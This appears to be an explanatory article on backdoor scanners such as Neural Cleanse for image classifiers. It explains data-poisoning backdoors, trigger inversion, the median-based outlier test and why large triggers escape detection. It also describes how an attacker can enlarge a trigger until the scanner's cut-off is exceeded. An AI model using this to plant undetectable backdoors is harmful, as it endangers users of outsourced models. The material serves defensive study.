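# Trigger-size assumptions and detection limits in backdoor scanners such as Neural Cleanse

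## Backdoors, triggers and what a model scanner does

A backdoor, which many papers call a trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has trained or written into a machine-learning model. The model works as its user expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small sticker in a photograph, it returns an output that the attacker chose. The threat exists because most organisations use some models they did not train themselves. They pay outside firms to do the training, or they download a finished model and adapt it, and either way an outsider has a chance to tamper with the model.

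A model scanner is a program that examines a finished model for backdoors. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method behind one large family of scanners. For each possible output, these scanners search for the smallest input change that makes the model produce that output, and they treat an unusually small change as evidence of a backdoor. This works only if the attacker's trigger is small by the measure the scanner uses.

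### A white square on a traffic sign

One of the test cases in *Neural Cleanse* is a classifier for German traffic signs. It takes a 32 × 32 pixel colour image and labels it as one of 43 types of sign. The trigger is a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the bottom right corner, where it does not cover the sign. It occupies 16 of the 1,024 pixels, about 1.6% of the image.

To install the backdoor, the attacker first picks a target label, the output that the trigger should force. The attacker then stamps the white square on a random subset of the training images, changes their labels to the target label and trains the network on the modified set. Wang and colleagues poisoned between 10% and 20% of the training data across their test cases. A label targeted by a backdoor is called infected.

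Nothing about the training procedure itself has to change. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the quantity that training minimises as a sum of two parts:

(total error on the clean images) + (total error on the poisoned images, measured against the attacker's labels)

The optimiser lowers the loss on the poisoned and clean images at once. The poisoned images show signs of every kind and reliably share only the square trigger, so the network can fit them by predicting their label whenever the square is present. The clean images have no square, so the network still needs the usual features of signs to fit them, and it learns both rules. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who introduced this attack in *BadNets*, located the trigger rule inside their networks. Their backdoored digit recogniser had filters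 in its first layer dedicated to the trigger, and their traffic-sign network had three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the image.

In symbols, let *f* be the model, *x* an image with correct label *y*, *B* the function that adds the trigger, and *t* the target label. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) defines a backdoor through such a trigger function and target label, and for a successful attack the two requirements are:

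*f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*B*(*x*)) = *t*

Real attacks satisfy these conditions approximately. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label. Guo and colleagues exclude images from the target class when they compute it, because a correctly classified target-class image would count as a success even without a backdoor. The attack success rate for the traffic-sign model was 97.40%.

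The backdoored model classified 96.51% of clean test images correctly, against 96.83% for a model that Wang and colleagues trained in the same way on clean data. A buyer who tests the model on held-out photographs would therefore have no reason to worry. Testing on more photographs would not help, since the attacker picked a trigger that does not occur in natural images. In the usual acceptance test, the user sets a minimum accuracy and rejects any model below it. The attacker knows about this test and trains the model to pass it.

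The BadNets experiments show the same thing with a physical object. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, meant to make the network label stop signs as speed-limit signs. It worked on 90.3% of stop signs, while average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the model without the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell more than the average, from 88.3% to 82.9%. But a user who has only the tampered model cannot compare it with a clean one, and 82.9% on one class looks like an ordinary weakness.

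An earlier paper suggested detecting a backdoor by checking whether a model's ordinary mistakes lean towards one label. Wang and colleagues tried this on their traffic-sign model, and it consistently failed.

Poisoning the training data is the best-known way to plant a backdoor. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* notes that an attacker can also alter the training code or edit a finished model's parameters before passing it on. Someone who receives only the finished model usually cannot tell which method the attacker used.

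### Backdoors, adversarial examples and universal perturbations

A neural network that nobody has tampered with can also misclassify altered inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified, often invisibly, to cause such an error. The attacker computes the modification for one particular image, and it generally has no effect on others. In contrast, the same backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images, and it works because somebody changed the model.

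That separation is not clean, because some adversarial changes work on many images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that builds a single faint pattern by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's predicted label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that pushes the image into another class, then scales the total back if it exceeds a fixed limit. The attack was tested on six standard networks without backdoors. A single pattern changed the predicted label of between 78% and 94% of unseen images, depending on the network, with no pixel value changing by more than 10 on images whose largest values average about 250.

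A universal perturbation of this kind only has to make the label wrong, whereas a backdoor forces one chosen label. In practice the difference is smaller, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the altered images mostly landed on a few "dominant labels", even though the algorithm was not set to favour them. An attacker can also use a universal perturbation as the trigger. Guo and colleagues describe an attack by Zhong and others that does this on the German traffic signs, where poisoning 1.7% to 4.7% of the training data gave an attack success rate of around 90%.

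This is a serious difficulty for a scanner. A backdoor differs from a universal perturbation in that somebody planted it, but a scanner has only the model's behaviour to go on, and that can look much the same in both cases. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, points out that an image patch that causes strong misclassification could be a planted trigger or an adversarial example. The teams who built the programme's test models tried to make them robust to adversarial examples so that the two would be easier to tell apart, but the confusion persisted. In this reference report, a natural backdoor is a small pattern that forces one output in a model nobody tampered with. Such a pattern can be just as useful to an attacker as a planted one, so whether a scanner is wrong to flag it depends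 partly on what the user wanted to know.

### What the scanner has to work with

Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has the trained model, a set of correctly labelled clean images and enough computing power to run and modify the model, but does not have the poisoned training data or know the trigger. The scanner must use these resources to determine whether the model has a backdoor and, if it does, identify the target label.

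Later work mostly keeps this setup and changes the details. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) scans customised versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It assumes that a security firm has the model's architecture and weights, a list of possible target classes and roughly 1,000 images, but again no triggered inputs. The images can be unlabelled and don't have to resemble those the model was built for. Guo and colleagues call a defence white-box when it can use the model's internal weights and activations, and black-box when it can only feed in inputs and read the outputs. The scanners most relevant here are white-box because they use gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the output.

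Scanners such as Neural Cleanse use trigger inversion, which reconstructs a possible trigger by using optimisation to search for an input change that forces a given output. The scanner treats each label in turn as the suspected target and looks for a single change that makes the network assign that label to all the clean images. The result is called the reversed trigger. It may differ from the attacker's trigger in shape, colour and position, because the search accepts any change that works and the network may respond to patterns other than the one used in training. The search clearly resembles the universal-perturbation algorithm, which explains why it also finds weaknesses that nobody planted.

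Two other defences have similar names but serve different purposes. One is a run-time filter, which tries to detect whether each incoming input carries a trigger. STRIP, for example, superimposes other images on the input and measures how much the predictions vary, since a trigger should keep forcing the same prediction. A filter has an advantage over a scanner because it receives the real trigger whenever the attacker uses it. But it has to run for as long as the model is in use, and it has to be fast. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which must decide at once.

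In training-data cleaning, the defender inspects the training set for poisoned examples and removes them before the model is trained on it. This requires the training set, which the buyer of a finished model lacks. Reese and colleagues say TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations get models from vendors and public repositories and often cannot see the data or process that produced them.

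### How a scanner can be wrong

A scanner misses a backdoor when it classifies a backdoored model as clean. It gets the target label wrong when it correctly detects a backdoor but reports a label other than the attacker's target. It raises a false alarm when it flags a clean model, or a clean label in a backdoored model.

Published accuracy figures do not always show whether a scanner identified the correct label. Guo and colleagues measure a detector by its true positive rate, which for a scanner is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its true negative rate, the share of clean models it passes. Misses lower the first rate and false alarms lower the second, but flagging a backdoored model because of an unrelated label lowers neither. The scoring counts this as a success, although the scanner has not found the backdoor and a repair aimed at that label may leave the backdoor in place.

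A scanner can also correctly identify a model as backdoored but flag clean labels along with the infected one. In a *Neural Cleanse* test on a model that recognises the faces of 1,283 people, the scanner flagged the infected label and 23 clean ones. Wang and colleagues did not consider this a problem in practice, because the flagged clean labels were easier to attack than the rest and their repair procedure could treat them all. That is reasonable if the aim is to harden the model, but it doesn't help an investigator work out which of the 24 flagged people the attacker wanted to impersonate.

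Misses and false alarms also have different consequences. A miss puts a backdoored model into service with a clean report. A false alarm can lead the user to discard a good model or repair it unnecessarily, and Reese and colleagues warn that repair always reduces accuracy on clean inputs to some degree. They also report that detectors can flag a badly trained network as backdoored because it keeps confusing one class with another, and that the competing teams spent much of their effort filtering out such cases.

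### What "trigger size" can mean

Papers on backdoor scanning report trigger sizes constantly, and they do not always mean the same quantity.

Trigger size most naturally means the area that the attacker altered. In the BadNets attack, a mask marks each pixel as 1 (replace it with the trigger) or 0 (leave it alone), and the size is the number of ones, which the attacker knows but the scanner does not. The white square on the traffic sign has a size of 16 pixels.

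The scanner can measure only the size of its own reversed trigger. Neural Cleanse uses a mask with values between 0 and 1, so that a pixel can be partly overwritten, and measures size as the sum of those values, the mask's L1 norm. For the traffic-sign model, the norm was 14.71, close to the 16 pixels the attacker had painted. The two measures differed much more on two face recognisers. On one, the attacker had painted 576 pixels and the norm was 171.11. On the other, the attacker had painted a square of 3,481 pixels and the norm was 311.24. That square covers 7% of the image, but the norm of the reversed trigger is equivalent to only about 0.6%, so the claim that Neural Cleanse "detects triggers of 7%" is true only if size means the painted area.

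The third meaning is the strength of the change at each pixel. Guo and colleagues describe attacks that blend a pattern into the image with a ratio between 0 and 1. At a ratio of 0.2, a pixel in the marked area is one-fifth pattern and four-fifths original. Universal perturbations are small only in this sense, since they cover the whole image but change each pixel slightly. CLIP-Inspector likewise limits how much its reversed trigger can change any one pixel but does not limit the trigger's area.

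A trigger can be small by one of these measures and large by another. Suppose an attacker blends a faint pattern over an entire 32 × 32 traffic-sign image at a ratio of 0.2. A person might not notice it, but as a Neural Cleanse mask it has the value 0.2 at all 1,024 pixels and a norm of about 205, nearly thirteen times that of the easily visible white square. The search might still find a smaller pattern that sets off the same backdoor, as it did on the face recognisers, but the faintness of the attacker's trigger doesn't guarantee that it will. For feature-space triggers, such as a photo filter or a slight warp, even the painted area is uninformative, because the change covers the whole image and differs from one image to the next.

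## How Neural Cleanse turns trigger size into a verdict

Neural Cleanse reduces the search for each label to one number, the L1 norm of the mask. For the 43-label traffic-sign classifier, this gives 43 numbers, and the verdict depends on whether any of them is much lower than the rest.

This procedure assumes that a working trigger sets an upper bound on the norm of its target label, which is true almost by definition. It also assumes that every clean label needs a far larger change, which only experiments can test.

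### The shortcut

Wang and colleagues picture a classifier as a space divided into regions, one for each label, with each dimension representing an input feature. In their illustration, the labels A, B and C lie in that order along a line. An input from C has to cross B's entire region before the model labels it A, so a single change that makes the model label every input A must be large.

A backdoor adds a dimension to this space that measures how strongly the trigger is present. An input from B or C then has to move only a short way along that dimension to reach A's region, whatever its other features. Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut, and Neural Cleanse looks for it by measuring how far inputs have to move.

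Let δ(*t*) be the size of the smallest single change that makes the model assign label *t* to every input. Suppose the attacker's trigger *T* has size |*T*| and sends every input to *t*. Then *T* is one of the changes that compete to be the smallest, and the smallest cannot be larger than any of its competitors:

δ(*t*) ≤ |*T*|

This argument holds for a trigger of any size and does not depend on how neural networks work. It requires that *T* works on every input and is the kind of change the scanner searches over. Real triggers only roughly meet the first condition. The white square on the traffic signs worked on 97.40% of test images, while the scanner searches for changes that work on more than 99%. A photo filter fails the second condition because no single mask and pattern can reproduce it on every image.

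The bound alone does not help a scanner, since clean labels might have equally small values. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second observation, which is that for every clean label *i*

|*T*| ≪ δ(*i*)

or in words, the trigger is far smaller than the smallest change that forces any clean label. This doesn't follow from the definition of a backdoor. The attacker chooses the left side, while the right side depends on the model and the task. Wang and colleagues justify the inequality by pointing out that attackers want to avoid detection and will keep their triggers small. That is reasonable if people are likely to look at the images, but an attacker whose images go straight into an automated system has less reason to be careful. The inequality can also fail from the other side, when a clean label has a natural backdoor and is easy to force for reasons unrelated to any attack.

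Because the scanner compares labels with one another, it also works only if most of them are clean. Wang and colleagues assume this, reasoning that an attacker is unlikely to risk detection by planting many backdoors in one model. In their tests, detection eventually failed as triggers grew larger or more labels were infected.

### Searching for the smallest mask

The search describes every possible trigger by a mask *m* and a pattern Δ. It applies them to each pixel of an image by the formula

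*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ

where *x* is the pixel's original value, *x*′ is the new one and Δ is the colour that the pattern has at that pixel. Each pixel has one mask value, which applies to all its colour channels, so for a 32 × 32 colour image the search has to set 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values.

A mask of zeros and ones is enough to describe the attacker's white square. Neural Cleanse also allows fractions because gradient-based optimisation works by adjusting values gradually. With only zeros and ones, the scanner would have to search through the possible sets of pixels, and there are far too many to try.

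For each candidate target label *t*, the scanner then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ·|*m*|

over a set of clean images. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is close to zero when the model gives label *t* nearly all the probability and grows as that probability falls. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask multiplied by a weight, λ, that determines how much the search cares about size.

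The size penalty depends only on the mask, not the pattern. Overwriting a pixel completely adds 1 to the penalty, however much its colour changes, and overwriting it partly adds less. To brighten a pixel from 100 to about 150 on a scale of 0 to 255, the search could use a mask value of 1 and a pattern value of 150, or a mask value of 0.32 and a pattern value of 255. The second option adds about a third as much. Its effect varies from image to image because some of the original pixel shows through, but it is the better choice if the model still predicts the target label. The mask's norm can therefore be well below the number of pixels that the reversed trigger changes.

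If λ is too large, the search shrinks the mask until it no longer forces the label, and if λ is too small, the mask works but is bigger than necessary. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the mask still forces the target label on more than 99% of the clean images. They report that detection was not sensitive to the exact percentage.

In the published search program, *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), λ starts at zero by default, so the search begins by finding any change that works, however large. After ten steps in a row with a success rate of at least 99%, the program switches the size penalty on. It then multiplies λ by 1.5 after every ten such steps in a row, to shrink the mask further, and divides it by about 1.84 after ten steps in a row below 99%, to let the mask work again. The program keeps the smallest mask that reached 99%. It stops early if λ has both risen and fallen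 and 20 steps in a row have each failed to reduce the smallest mask norm by more than 1%.

If no mask for a label reaches 99%, the program saves the last one it tried. The outlier test described below uses every saved mask, so for such a label it includes a norm that is not the size of a working trigger. Wang and colleagues also warn users of the code that incorrect configuration has led to poor detection in several cases they have seen.

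A search that finds a working trigger may not have found the smallest one, because gradient-based optimisation can stop at a local minimum. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, 2022) drops the mask and directly minimises the changes to individual pixels. This method found triggers that changed fewer pixels and had a higher attack success rate than those from existing methods. The bound δ(*t*) ≤ |*T*| applies only to the true minimum, so the norm Neural Cleanse returns can exceed the size of the attacker's trigger. If the search falls equally short on every label, this may do little harm, since only the comparison between labels matters. Neural Cleanse risks missing the backdoor when the search does worse on the infected label than on the clean ones.

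### When a norm counts as too small

Neural Cleanse compares each label's norm with those of the same model's other labels rather than with a fixed threshold, because a norm of 50 might be typical for one model and very low for another.

The scanner uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) to judge how unusual each label's norm is. To compute the MAD, it finds the median norm, measures each label's distance from it and takes the median of those distances. One extreme label barely changes either figure. If the scanner instead counted how many standard deviations each norm lay below the mean, an infected label would lower the mean and inflate the standard deviation, which would make that label look less unusual.

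The scanner then multiplies the MAD by 1.4826. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD is 0.6745 times the standard deviation. Multiplying by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, turns it into an estimate of the standard deviation. A label's anomaly index is then

|norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

and Neural Cleanse marks a label as infected if the index is above 2 and the norm is below the median. Norms far above the median do not count, because they belong to labels that are unusually hard to force, and a backdoor has the opposite effect.

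Wang and colleagues say that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. The claim is too strong, because even in a normal distribution with no outliers, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. That would be about one label in a clean 43-label model and about 29 in a clean 1,283-label model. Their clean models of both sizes had no label past the threshold, which suggests that the norms are not normally distributed at the low end. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is asymmetric and cite later statistical work that extends the MAD to such cases. The threshold of 2 worked on their models, but it has no known error rate.

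### A worked example

Wang and colleagues distribute a backdoored traffic-sign model with their code and show what the outlier test prints for it:

| Quantity | Printed value |
|---|---|
| Median norm | 64.466667 |
| MAD | 13.238736 |
| Norm of label 33 | 16.117647 |
| Anomaly index | 3.652087 |

Label 33 lies 48.35 below the median. Dividing this by the printed MAD gives 3.65, which matches the printed index. The program therefore does not apply the constant at this step, so the printed "MAD" must already include it.

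The other printed figures support the reading that the printed MAD, 13.24, already includes the constant 1.4826. Both norms are whole multiples of 1/255 (16,439/255 and 4,110/255), as expected if the program read the masks from image files with 256 levels of grey. With 43 labels, the unscaled MAD is the difference between two norms, so it should also be a whole multiple of 1/255. The printed value is not, but dividing it by 1.4826 gives 8.93, which matches 2,277/255 to within rounding error. A reader who took 13.24 for the unscaled MAD and multiplied it by the constant would get an index of only 2.46.

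The unscaled figure also means that about half of the labels have norms between 55.5 and 73.4, while label 33 is at 16.1. If this model has the same 4 × 4 trigger as the one in the paper, the search returned a norm slightly above the trigger's 16 pixels. The verdict is still correct because the gap between label 33 and the rest is so wide.

The threshold index of 2 corresponds to a norm of 64.47 − 2 × 13.24, or about 38. In this model, Neural Cleanse would flag a backdoor whose reversed trigger has a norm of 30 but miss one with a norm of 45, even though 45 is well below the median.

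The index also has an upper limit. Because a norm cannot be negative, the index cannot exceed the median divided by the scaled MAD, which is 4.87 here. If the norms of a model's clean labels varied so much that the scaled MAD was more than half the median, no label could reach an index of 2, and the test would miss a backdoor whatever the size of its trigger.

### Results on six backdoored models

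Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models, each with one infected label. They made four with the BadNets method, using a white square as the trigger and a randomly chosen target label. The other two were face recognisers from the team that developed a different attack, the Trojan Attack, which does not require the original training data. The attacker picks certain neurons inside a finished model, designs a trigger that activates them strongly and then retrains the model to connect those neurons to the target label. One of the two face recognisers had a square trigger, and the other had a watermark of text and a symbol.

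All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. In every backdoored model, the infected label had a smaller trigger norm than any clean label. This directly supports the assumed gap between infected and clean labels, at least for these attacks. In two of the models, the scanner flagged some clean labels along with the infected one.

The searches behind these results used training images, which the buyer of a model may not have. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with half of the held-out test images instead, and again every backdoored model scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. They also replaced the white square in the four BadNets models with a square of randomly coloured pixels, and the scanner detected all four. On the traffic-sign model, it also detected triggers of other shapes, including a triangle and a checkerboard.

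None of these triggers was very large. The white squares covered 1% to 2% of the image, and the two Trojan Attack triggers covered about 7%. The attackers also did not try to enlarge the norm of the reversed trigger or shrink the norms for clean labels. The evaluation shows that Neural Cleanse works on a small number of models that meet its assumptions.

### Why the reversed trigger shrinks

The reversed triggers in all six models had a smaller norm than the originals, though by very different amounts.

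| Model | Labels | Original norm | Reversed norm | Reversed as share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

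In the BadNets models, the recovered trigger differs from the original partly because the network may respond best to a slightly different pattern from the one in the training data. Wang and colleagues also point to the size penalty, which removes redundant pixels. If the network responds to a white corner even when some of its pixels aren't white, the search lowers the mask's norm by leaving some pixels out. Fractional mask values can reduce the norm further.

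Much of a trigger can be redundant. PubFig images are 224 × 224 pixels, and the attacker's trigger is a square 24 pixels wide. The reversed trigger appeared in the same place with several pixels missing, and its norm was less than a third of the original's. The traffic-sign model's trigger has only 16 pixels in total, which leaves much less to remove.

In the Trojan Attack models, by contrast, the reversed triggers appeared in other parts of the image and did not look like the originals. Wang and colleagues describe both reversed triggers as at least ten times smaller than the originals, although by their own figures the watermark shrank only about sixfold. They suggest that retraining a model around a few chosen neurons also affects other neurons, so a wider range of patterns can activate the backdoor. The search then finds the smallest of these patterns, which need not be the attacker's.

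Measurements inside the networks support this explanation. For each model, Wang and colleagues listed the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most to the original trigger, and the 1% that mattered most to the reversed trigger. The number of neurons on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, was 0.89 for the traffic-sign model and at least 0.58 for all the BadNets models, but only 0.10 and 0.12 for the two Trojan Attack models. In those two models, the reversed triggers produced the target label mostly through different neurons.

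This shrinkage helps detection because the scanner can find a backdoor that responds to a compact pattern even if the attacker's trigger is much larger. It is less helpful for learning what the attacker's trigger looks like or for removing the backdoor. When Wang and colleagues disabled the 30% of neurons in the Trojan Square model that responded most to the reversed trigger, that trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the model to give correct labels to images with the reversed trigger cut the original trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

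### The cost of scanning every label

The scanner doesn't know the target label in advance, so it must search every label, and scan time grows with their number. On the face recogniser with 1,283 labels, each search took an average of 14.6 seconds on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card, and the full scan took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues report about 10 minutes for all 43 labels of the sample traffic-sign model, nearly the same time per label. Larger networks take much longer to scan. A full scan of a Trojan Attack model, with 2,622 labels and bigger images, could take up to 17 days.

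Wang and colleagues reduce the computation by stopping most searches early. They noticed that a search finds an approximate answer in its first few iterations and then only refines it. They therefore run all the searches side by side and rank the labels by norm after each iteration. This stage ends once more than 50 of the 100 labels with the lowest norms have stayed in that group from one iteration to the next, ten times in a row. The scanner then runs the full search on those 100 labels and on another 100 picked at random, because the lowest norms alone would distort the estimates of the median and the spread.

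On the 1,283-label model, the early stage took 35 minutes and the full searches another 44, for a total of 1.3 hours. The scanner still found the infected label, with an anomaly index of 3.92 compared with 3.91 for the full scan. The infected label's rank settled after roughly 12 iterations. The shortcut depends on the rank settling early, because a label whose backdoor takes many iterations to find could be dropped before the full search begins. Wang and colleagues also used the shortcut on the Trojan Attack models, but they compared it with a full scan only on the 1,283-label model.

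Scanning for source-specific backdoors can remain slow even with early stopping, because the scanner may have to search every pair of original and target labels separately. The number of searches then grows with the square of the number of labels, and a model with 23 classes has 506 such pairs. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* describes a 23-class model from the second round of the TrojAI programme that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning within 15 hours.

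## How large a trigger can be before the size test fails

A large enough trigger defeats Neural Cleanse's outlier test because the infected label's norm no longer stands out from those of the clean labels. The size needed varies greatly. In published tests, the scanner missed triggers covering 8% of the image on one task but detected triggers covering 39% on another.

### The cut-off applies to the reversed trigger

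For a norm below the median, an anomaly index above 2 means that

norm < median − 2 × scaled MAD

The right-hand side is the cut-off, about 38 for the sample traffic-sign model. It depends almost entirely on the clean labels. If the clean labels' norms had varied more, with a scaled MAD of 20 instead of 13.24, the cut-off would have been about 24. The scanner would then have missed a reversed trigger with a norm of 30, which it now catches.

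A norm of 38 is equivalent to 38 fully overwritten pixels, or 3.7% of a 32 × 32 image. It would be a mistake to conclude that the scanner misses every trigger covering more than 3.7% of the image. The cut-off applies to the norm of the reversed trigger, which can be much smaller than the area the attacker painted. Suppose the attacker paints *A* pixels and the norm of the reversed trigger is a fraction *s* of that. The scanner then flags the label if

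*s* × *A* < median − 2 × scaled MAD

In the six models from the original evaluation, *s* ranged from 0.92 for the traffic signs to 0.09 for one of the face recognisers. With a cut-off of 38, a trigger would escape detection above about 41 pixels if *s* were 0.92, but only above about 420 if it were 0.09. Finding *s* for a particular model requires running the search. An attacker can run it too, and can keep enlarging the trigger until the norm exceeds the cut-off.

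### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested larger triggers on the traffic-sign task, using white squares from 4 × 4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16 × 16 (25%). The norm of the reversed trigger grew with the square. Beyond 14 × 14 pixels (19% of the image), the norm was no longer distinguishable from those of the clean labels, and the anomaly index fell below 2.

If the clean labels in these models had norms like those in the sample model, the reversed trigger for the 14 × 14 square had a norm below 38, less than a fifth of the 196 painted pixels. The search kept 92% of the 4 × 4 square, probably because less of the smaller square is redundant.

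Wang and colleagues report an anomaly index for each trigger size, averaged over ten rounds. The average can be above 2 even if the scanner missed the backdoor in some rounds, so it may have missed some triggers smaller than 14 × 14.

Neural Cleanse also detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image on the face recogniser with 1,283 labels. On handwritten digits the limit was 18%, roughly a 12 × 12 square in a 28 × 28 image. The larger triggers caused no additional false alarms.

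Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) found a much lower limit in *ABS*, which introduced a competing scanner. They trained VGG19, a standard 19-layer network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, and varied the trigger from 2% to 25% of the image. Neural Cleanse detected all the backdoors with triggers covering up to 4% of the image, 40% of those with 6% triggers and none with larger triggers. Liu and colleagues counted a flagged model as a detection only if the scanner's list of infected labels included the real target.

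Most of the triggers in their main comparison of the two scanners covered about 6% of the image. With the full training set, Neural Cleanse detected 60% of the backdoored VGG models on CIFAR-10, compared with 40% in the size test. The 60% is an average over seven kinds of trigger, including two that perturb the image instead of covering part of it, so the figures need not match, but the difference is a reason to treat both as approximate.

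Liu and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the original evaluation, which they say found Neural Cleanse less effective on triggers larger than 6% of the image. But Wang and colleagues put the limit for traffic signs at 19%. The disagreement remains even on the same set of images. In the *ABS* comparison, Neural Cleanse detected only 60% to 78% of the backdoors in the three kinds of traffic-sign network that Liu's team trained.

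*Reliable backdoor attack detection for various size of backdoor triggers* (Rah and Cho, 2025) reports what may be an even lower limit. Rah and Cho planted white squares of six sizes in images of handwritten digits and ran 50 tests for each size. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in 47 to 49 tests for every size up to 4 × 4 pixels, but in none at 8 × 8 or 16 × 16. A 4 × 4 square covers 2% of the image and an 8 × 8 square covers 8%. They tested no sizes in between, so detection could have started to fail anywhere in that range.

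| Experiment | Images | Labels | Largest size with reliable detection | First reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Faces | 1,283 | 39% | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Traffic signs | 43 | 19%, on average | Above 19% |
| Wang and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 10 | 18% | Above 18% |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 4% | 6%, where 60% of backdoors escaped |
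| Rah and Cho | Handwritten digits | 10 | 2% | 8%, where all escaped |

### Why the limits disagree

Wang and colleagues attribute the limit largely to the norms of the clean labels, which follows from the formula for the cut-off. They add that these norms reflect how distinct the classes are, and that a model with more labels will have larger norms. They did not test this by changing only the number of labels, and their three tasks also differ in image size, image content and network. The limit does rise with the number of labels, but it is only about one percentage point higher with 43 labels than with 10.

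The number of labels also cannot explain why the limit was 18% for digits and about 4% for CIFAR-10, since both tasks have ten. The difference may come from how distinct the classes are. When Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the clean label "deer" in a CIFAR-10 model, it returned a pattern that looked like antlers. If a small picture of antlers is enough to make the model classify an image as a deer, the clean label has a low norm, and a few such labels would lower the cut-off. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

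Detection fell when Liu and colleagues gave the scanner less clean data. On CIFAR-10 models with 6% triggers, it dropped from about 67% with all 50,000 training images to 20% with ten images, one for each class. With so few images, the search can find a small pattern that pushes all of them into a clean label, even though the pattern might fail on other images. The norms for clean labels then fall towards the norm for the infected label. The amount of clean data does not explain the disagreement over traffic signs, because both teams gave the scanner the full training set.

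The result also depends on chance, because the search starts from a random mask and pattern. One CIFAR-10 model had a yellow rectangle as its trigger and "airplane" as its target label. Liu and colleagues had a 60% chance of recovering something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of getting a pattern that resembled a wing. A wing is a normal feature of the class, so the pattern's norm may be no smaller than those of the clean labels. A scan can therefore miss a backdoor that another scan of the same model detects, so they ran Neural Cleanse five times and averaged the results.

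Even when the trigger is small, the result can depend on the network. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, kept the trigger at 3.5% of the image and tested four networks with 19 to 152 layers. They trained a clean and a backdoored version of each network on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, for eight pairs in total. Every backdoor worked on more than 99% of triggered images. Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly in only one pair, VGG19 on CIFAR-10. It flagged both models in two of the traffic-sign pairs and neither model in the other five pairs.

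Qiu and colleagues suggest that the search may be harder in deeper networks because they rely on more abstract features. They noticed that the reversed triggers for deeper networks looked less like the attacker's patch and more like the target class. The *ABS* results do not fit this explanation well, since Neural Cleanse detected 73% of the backdoors in both a 32-layer and a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, compared with 60% in the 19-layer VGG. The 110-layer network had only 1.7 million parameters, while the 101-layer network in the later study had 42.5 million, so perhaps parameter count matters more than depth. With one pair of models per combination, some failures could also be due to chance. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports a similar miss on a ResNet50, a 50-layer network, and argues that the scanner's settings need careful tuning for each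 dataset, network and trigger.

Liu and colleagues found that tuning the scanner helped only to a limited extent. They gave it one image per class and changed the required success rate, the learning rate and a multiplier that controls the weight of the size penalty. Reducing the multiplier from 2 to 1 raised detection on VGG models from 27% to 60%, but the share of clean models correctly passed fell from 100% to 72%. Adding altered copies of the ten images raised detection on another network from 40% to 60%, but the share of clean models passed fell from 85% to 40%. These tests do not show how much tuning would help a user with plenty of clean images.

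The low limit in the Rah and Cho study may come from its setup. They poisoned 3% of the training data, using only images of the digit nine, which they relabelled as zero. Wang and colleagues poisoned at least 10% and chose the images at random. Rah and Cho describe the search as altering a test image of a nine until the model assigns it each of the other labels. If they searched on one image at a time, the task was much easier than finding a single change that works on every image, and the clean labels would have had unusually low norms, which would lower the cut-off. They did not test whether this explains the misses.

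Their formula for the anomaly index also leaves out the constant 1.4826, but this cannot be the cause. Leaving it out makes the MAD smaller and the index larger, so the scanner flags labels more readily. In the sample traffic-sign model, this change would raise the cut-off from 38 to about 47.

Neural Cleanse therefore has no single percentage limit. To find the limit for a particular kind of model, a user would have to plant triggers of increasing size in comparable models and scan those models, preferably with several random seeds for each size.

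### Whether large triggers matter

Wang and colleagues accept that large triggers can escape detection, but they point out that a larger trigger is generally easier for a person to see, so an attacker who enlarges it to get past the scanner is more likely to be noticed. For example, a white square covering a quarter of a traffic sign would look odd to anyone who saw the photograph.

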